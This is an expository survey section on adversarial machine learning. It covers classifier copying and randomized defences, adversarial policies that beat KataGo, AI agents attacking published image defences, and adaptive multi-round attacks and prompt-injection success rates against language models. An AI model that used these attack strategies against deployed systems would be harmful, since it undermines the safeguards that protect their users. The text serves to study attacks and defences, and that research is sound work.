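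### When a defender's model can be learned

Papernot and colleagues showed that an attacker could imitate particular models. In an earlier theoretical paper, *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (2014), Vorobeychik and Li proved that such imitation must be possible under certain conditions. If a defender can efficiently learn the best classifier in some family, an attacker who sees enough inputs labelled by that classifier can efficiently learn to imitate it as closely as desired.

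The proof relies on the fact that the defender's learning method works for any data, so the attacker can run it on the classifier's own answers. The attacker's task is in one way easier than the defender's, because the family is certain to contain a perfect solution, the classifier itself. Vorobeychik and Li checked the result with two kinds of spam filter trained on emails from Enron. The learning method that built better filters was also better at copying them.

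The theorem only covers how often the copy agrees with the original on ordinary inputs, so an attack that fools even a very close copy may still fail on the original. The theorem also requires a learning method that works efficiently for every possible set of data, and nobody has shown that large neural networks have one.

A defender can make copying harder by switching at random between two classifiers. Let p be the probability of using the first one, and Δ the share of inputs on which the two disagree. Vorobeychik and Li assume that an attacker can always find an input that fools whichever classifier they choose to target. If the defender happens to use the other one, the attack still works with probability 1 − Δ. An attack on the first classifier therefore succeeds with probability

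p + (1 − p)(1 − Δ) = 1 − (1 − p)Δ.

Suppose a defender switches at random between two classifiers that disagree on a fraction Δ of inputs, using the first with probability p. An attack on the second succeeds with probability 1 − pΔ. The attacker targets whichever classifier the defender uses more often, so the defender's best choice is to use each half the time, even if one is much more accurate. The success rate is then 1 − Δ/2. If the classifiers disagree on 10 per cent of inputs, random switching reduces the attack's success rate only from 100 to 95 per cent.

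Two very accurate classifiers agree on nearly everything, so switching between them offers almost no protection. This leads to the odd conclusion that the defender would do better with two bad classifiers, which Vorobeychik and Li don't recommend. The conclusion comes partly from their assumption that the classifiers disagree no more often on attacks than on ordinary inputs. Fenaux and colleagues' results show that classifiers can disagree far more often on attacks. Most of the attacks they made with defended CIFAR-10 substitutes had a modest effect on undefended models, and vice versa, although both kinds of model label most ordinary images correctly.

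Vorobeychik and Li reach a different answer for indiscriminate attacks, such as mass spam, in which the attacker can't pick one input that is certain to succeed. The defender should usually use the more accurate classifier. Switching randomly between two classifiers gains little because the attack does about the same damage to both.

### Whether to reveal a defence

An attack works better when the substitute matches the target, so it helps an attacker to know whether the target has a defence. Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a game in which the defender chooses a defended or an undefended model, and the attacker chooses a defended or an undefended substitute. The target's error rates under one attack, VNI-FGSM, on ImageNet are as follows:

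| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended substitute | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended substitute | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the attacker knows the defender always uses a defended model, the attacker will use a defended substitute, and the error rate will be 36.41 per cent. An undefended model would do slightly better against that substitute, at 34.84 per cent, because it makes fewer mistakes on ordinary images and this attack transfers poorly to it. But if the defender always used an undefended model, the attacker would use an undefended substitute, and the error rate would be 58.16 per cent.

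The solution is a mixed strategy, in which the defender chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Let q be the probability of using the undefended model. The best q makes the attacker's two options equally good:

58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q).

This gives q = 21.53 per cent. The error rate is then 36.07 per cent whichever substitute the attacker uses. If q were smaller, the attacker would do better with the defended substitute, and if it were larger, with the undefended one. By the same reasoning, the attacker should use an undefended substitute 5.28 per cent of the time. Vorobeychik and Li's defender uses each classifier equally often because each is equally vulnerable to an attack aimed at it. Here the undefended model is much more vulnerable to such an attack than the defended one, so the defender should use it less often.

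Compared with always using the defended model, the mixed strategy prevents only 0.34 errors per 100 attacked images. If the attacker found out each time which model was in use, the average error rate would rise to about 41 per cent. A defender who thinks there is more than a 7 per cent chance of this would do better to use the defended model every time.

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security. In their transparent version of the game, the defender must pick one model and announce it. This increased the error rate in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points. But a defender could also be transparent by publishing the probabilities and keeping only the result of each draw secret. In the ImageNet example, an attacker who knows that q is 21.53 per cent still can't achieve more than 36.07 per cent with either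 substitute.

How often the defender should use each model depends on which attacks are available. If the attacker can choose any of the nine attacks on ImageNet, the defender should use the undefended model only 11.73 per cent of the time, and announcing a single choice leaves the defender 0.18 percentage points worse off. On CIFAR-10, the defended model makes fewer errors than the undefended one against VNI-FGSM with either substitute, so the defender should always use it and can announce this without making the attack more effective.

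## Attacks found by trained models and AI agents

An iterative attack starts over with each photograph, and a person has to design it. Researchers have since automated parts of this work. Some have trained networks to alter images directly, and others have trained game-playing programs to beat one particular opponent. They have also asked AI agents, language models that can run code and use other tools, to break published defences. If a machine can find a useful error cheaply, an attacker may not need an expert.

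### Networks that alter an image in one pass

In *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, Baluja and Fischer (2017) trained a neural network to produce adversarial examples. The attacker's network, g, takes a photograph x and returns an altered version, g(x). Let f(x) be the list of class probabilities that the target model gives for x. Training adjusts g to make the following loss as small as possible across many photographs, in the form given by the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018):

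β × L_X(g(x), x) + L_Y(f(g(x)), f(x)).

The first term, L_X, grows as the altered picture moves away from the original. The second, L_Y, is small when the attacker's chosen class has the highest probability and the rest of the target's output has changed as little as possible. For the ship photograph, a good g returns a picture that still looks like a ship but is labeled "frog" by the target. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms, and a larger β gives fainter changes that fool the target less often.

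Training g takes a lot of computation, but afterwards the attacker can alter a new photograph by running g once. If training takes as much computation as two million steps of an iterative attack, and the iterative attack needs 100 steps per image, then training g saves computation only if the attacker wants to alter more than about 20,000 images.

These networks can be very effective against the model they were trained against. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a similar network by Hayes and Danezis reduced one classifier's accuracy on MNIST digits from 99.4 to 0.77 per cent, and another's on CIFAR-10 from 91.4 to 6.8 per cent. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the transfer of Baluja and Fischer's examples to other models as fairly poor, although it improved when they trained g against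 several targets at once.

AdvGAN, introduced in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018), adds a third network called a discriminator. The discriminator classifies images as altered or original, so the attacker's network has to fool both the discriminator and the target (*AdvGAN++*, 2019). AdvGAN's images fooled defended models more often than those from competing attacks. However, the attacker had no knowledge of the defences in these tests, so the results are weak evidence of how the defences would perform against an adaptive attack.

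The speed may be more useful to defenders than to attackers. Adversarial training needs a constant supply of new examples, so a fast generator could save a great deal of work. But the model changes as it trains, so a generator that fooled an earlier version may not fool the current one. The 2019 review suggests training the two networks against each other, but warns that the classifier might lose its resistance to earlier attacks as it adapts to new ones.

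### Winning without standing up

An attacker often can't edit a model's input. A pedestrian, for example, can affect a self-driving car's camera image only by moving in front of the car. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied this kind of attacker in *Adversarial Policies*, using games between simulated robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Earlier researchers had trained the runner by self-play, in which a program improves by playing many games against versions of itself.

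Gleave and colleagues kept the runner fixed and trained a new blocker to beat it. The blocker had black-box access, so it could see the runner's actions but not its parameters. A fixed opponent makes the attacker's problem simpler. Let s be the current state of the game, a the attacker's action and π the victim's rule for choosing its own action. The next state follows from

T(s, a, π(s)),

where T describes the physics of the game. Since π never changes, the outcome depends only on s and a. The victim has become part of the environment, like gravity, and the attacker only has to learn how this one environment behaves.

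The new blocker won 86 per cent of its games, compared with 47 per cent for an ordinary blocker. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, never standing up, and the runner fell over without being touched. Its training took 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent of what the victims had used, and ran for about eight hours on four processor cores.

To find out why this worked, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then won 99 per cent of games against the adversary, although it did worse against an ordinary blocker. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed. Unusual behaviour alone wasn't enough to win, because blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1 per cent of games.

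The attack was less reliable when the adversary had less freedom. In a sumo game where falling over meant losing, the adversary beat one victim by kneeling in the centre of the ring but did worse than ordinary opponents against two others. It did even worse when the wrestlers had simpler, four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues connect this drop to the number of values that describe the adversary's position, which fell from 24 to 15. That explanation would fit the results on high-dimensional images, but the two kinds of body also differ in other ways.

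Training the runner further against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runner, they found a new adversary that lay down where the runner would trip over it and won at least as often as the first.

### How a weak player beats a superhuman Go program

These robots were not especially skilled, so they may have been easy to beat. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) chose a much stronger victim, KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program and well beyond the best human players. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

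KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from a given position. It also searches through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

Wang and colleagues had gray-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its parameters. They trained an adversary on games against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weaker versions and moving on to stronger ones. A normal Go program searches ahead by assuming that its opponent chooses moves the same way it does. The adversary instead ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, including the bad ones.

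The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing its turn too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a simple rule about when KataGo may pass, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the modified KataGo.

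Repeating the training against the protected program exposed a more serious weakness. The new adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. An amateur could prevent this by capturing the adversary's small group inside the ring first. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

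Let V(s) be KataGo's true chance of winning from position s, and let V̂(s) be its estimate of that chance. KataGo chooses moves that lead to a high V̂. The adversary needs a position where V̂ is high but V is low, and KataGo's moves help create one because the estimate stays high as KataGo plays into the trap. By the time the estimate falls, no move can save the ring. More search helps only if it reveals the capture early enough, since KataGo uses the same mistaken network to evaluate the positions the search reaches.

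This adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, which is enough search for superhuman play. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million visits, a search that takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the adversary took 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, and a later estimate is 10 per cent.

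The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the adversary still loses to human amateurs. Its local knowledge defeats KataGo's greater general skill. It has to predict KataGo's replies only along one narrow line of play, and it can play very badly everywhere else. KataGo has to judge correctly every position an opponent can steer it into, out of about 10¹⁷² possible positions.

The attack also works under tighter restrictions than most attacks on images. An attacker can change all 3,072 values in a photograph at once, whereas the Go adversary can place only one legal stone per turn, and KataGo moves between those turns.

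Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, both also superhuman. These rates are low, but a player this weak would normally win no games. People were better at transferring the attack. After studying the adversary's games, one of the researchers, a Go expert, won over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. Players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before the adversary did.

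### Three defences for Go programs

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to remove the weakness. They considered Go unusually favorable to a defender because the programs play far better than people, an opponent has few legal moves, and robustness need not conflict with playing well.

KataGo's developer had already tried the first defence. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games, initially 0.08 per cent, began from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Tseng and colleagues trained new ones that beat the improved program. Most used a variation of the ring attack. One exploited a different mistake, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

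For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary against KataGo and training KataGo against that adversary. After nine rounds, KataGo beat almost every adversary it had trained against. The final adversary, trained after KataGo's last round, still won often, and so did a new adversary that had not trained against KataGo's intermediate versions.

The third defence changed the network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that this might explain why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but it had the same weakness.

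The table gives the results. The third column compares the adversary's total training computation with the victim's.

| Defence | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's training, as a share of the victim's | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
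| Nine rounds, new adversary | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Nine rounds, final adversary | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, especially when the defended program searched more. The new adversary that won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. But the defence also weakened the program's play. The original KataGo beat the nine-round version in 66 per cent of games when both used 4,096 visits.

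The third column partly overstates the attacker's efficiency, because the victim's total includes all the computation KataGo needed to learn Go. The vision transformer's figure understates it, because that program had little training and the adversary's total includes an earlier attack on KataGo. Adapting that attack took about 410 days on one graphics processor, compared with 563 for training the vision transformer.

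In the nine rounds, which allow a more useful comparison, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Resisting a known attack takes relatively little computation, but the defender has to keep searching for new ones. Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage, though they think a Go program might become fully robust if it could train on a large enough collection of attacks. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while an adversary trains against it, which no victim in these experiments did.

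The third experiment makes convolution an unlikely cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only plays against a copy of itself may never explore the positions it evaluates wrongly, because its opponent makes the same errors.

### Agents that attack published defences

In the Go experiments, the machine found the strategy through a training method that people designed. AI agents can take over more of the work. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this with *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that gives an agent the code of a defended image classifier and 1,000 images. The agent has to return altered versions of the images, keeping the changes within a fixed limit, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The attack succeeds if it reduces the classifier's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on the original images. Researchers publish papers on this same task, so the benchmark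 directly measures useful research work.

Carlini and colleagues searched over 600,000 papers for defences and identified 211 suitable papers with public code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours of work, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, which contains known defences rewritten to be short and easy to analyse.

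The agents did much better on the course exercises than on real research code. The table shows the share of defences each attacker broke, using figures from the version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

| Attacker | Course exercises | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
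| Strongest group of agents | 87% | 37% |

Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4 scored almost the same on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real defences. Testing on the exercises alone would have missed most of this progress. Similar exercises are common in computer security, so scores on them may be a poor guide to what an agent can do with real software.

Many of the agents' failures had little to do with how robust the defences were. In the earlier version of the study, Claude Sonnet 3.7 got only 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the form an attack needs. It obtained a gradient for 22 and broke 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. A defence that survives because its code is out of date gives its users no real protection, because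 a person or a better programming agent could get the code working.

When an agent obtained a gradient that turned out to be useless, it never correctly identified how to repair it. Such gradients are called obfuscated gradients, a problem Athalye and colleagues described in 2018. Some of the defences had published attacks that the models might have seen in training. But giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not improve its results much, so memory probably explains little of its success.

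All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and programming agents have improved greatly since, so 37 per cent probably understates what current agents could do. *Claudini* (2026) already reports a stronger result for attacks on language models, in which agents built on 2026 models designed attack methods that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The paper argues that automated attacks should become the minimum test of any defence.

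### Attackers that adjust after each refusal

A language model can also attack another model by writing to it, reading the reply and trying something else. Jain, Hartmann and Li measured this in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at ICML in 2026. In each of its 21 scenarios, one model attacks and another defends. The attacker sees the defender's earlier replies and can change its approach over 15 rounds. The defender has no memory of earlier rounds.

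In the first round, attacks succeeded between 0 and 1 per cent of the time, so a test that gave each attacker one try would have found almost no successful attacks. Over 15 rounds, the success rate rose to between 8.3 and 19.0 per cent, depending on the defender.

It is less clear how much the attackers gained by adapting. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 14 per cent of the time, even if the attacker learned nothing from the replies. That is within the measured range. A comparison with attackers who try 15 times without seeing the replies would separate the effect of adapting from the effect of repeated attempts.

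Two defenders can have similar average attack success rates but very different weaknesses. Attacks succeeded 8.3 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1 per cent against GPT-5.4, rates that Jain and colleagues treat as equivalent. In one scenario, however, the rates were 60 per cent for Opus and 7 per cent for GPT-5.4. These two figures are rough, since the number of transcripts implies only about 15 contests per defender in each scenario, but their uncertainty ranges (36 to 80 per cent and 1 to 30 per cent) don't overlap. For an attacker who knows which scenario to choose, the relevant figure is the 60 per cent rate rather than the average.

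Different attackers also find different weaknesses. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a defender who tested with only the best one could have missed more than half of these attacks.

### Who gains from automation

Defenders can also run automated attacks on every new version of a model before releasing it, train the model on whatever the attacks find, and test again. The Go results support this plan for known adversaries, since training against one took little compute and worked well. But what KataGo learned from one ring attack often did not carry over to the next.

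Some developers have made their models much harder than others to attack with prompt injection, which hides instructions in material a language model reads, such as a web page. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers allowed up to 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0 per cent of cases against Claude Opus 5, 5.9 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5 and 20.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores don't measure how much of this resistance came from training on machine-found attacks, and the post adds that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case.

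The number of attempts matters because automation makes attacks easy to repeat. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one success rose to 33.6 per cent with ten attempts and 63 per cent with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the figure for a hundred would have been more than 99 per cent, so some cases must be much harder to attack than others. Persistence therefore helps an attacker less than the single-attempt figure suggests, but it still helps a lot, and a result for 15 attempts may not hold for a program that can make thousands.

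*Tipping the Scales*, a report on cyber operations by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), argues that the cost of running AI models, known as inference cost, could give attackers an advantage. Most automated security tools have so far needed little computation, so defenders could afford to use them everywhere. The most capable AI systems increasingly need a lot of computation for each task. If this continues, according to CNAS, defenders may be unable to afford the best tools for everything they have to protect, while attackers can still afford to use them on one part.

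Suppose a company has 10,000 components and an attacker needs to examine only ten. If examining a component costs $1, the company pays $10,000 and the attacker pays $10. If it costs $500, the company pays $5 million and the attacker pays $5,000. The company pays a thousand times as much in both cases, but at the higher price it may have to leave most components unexamined. The attacker can then look for an error in a component the company never checked.

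This is a forecast, and CNAS also says that AI has so far helped defenders on balance and that the future balance is not fixed. The costs in *AutoAdvExBench* don't yet fit the forecast. Running an agent cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, so testing all 75 would have cost about $40 to $280, which almost any developer could afford. But these agents failed on most real defences, and more capable agents that work for longer may cost far more.

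The Go experiments fit the argument better. Nearly all the computation in the nine rounds of defence went to searching for attacks. A new adversary, trained with only 5 per cent as much computation as the victim, then won most games at 512 visits. If each new weakness takes a lot of computation to find and fixing it does little to prevent the next, the computation the defender needs keeps growing.

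Unlike the company in the example, a defender of a machine learning model can protect every user with a single search, because all copies of the model share the same parameters. The developer can therefore spread the cost of the search across all users. The shared parameters also help an attacker, who can exploit an error found in one copy on all the others until the developer updates them.

Automation also doesn't remove the obstacles Luo described for malware that has to learn from live systems. Wang and colleagues avoided them because KataGo is free to download, so their adversary could play as many practice games as it needed before facing an opponent in public.
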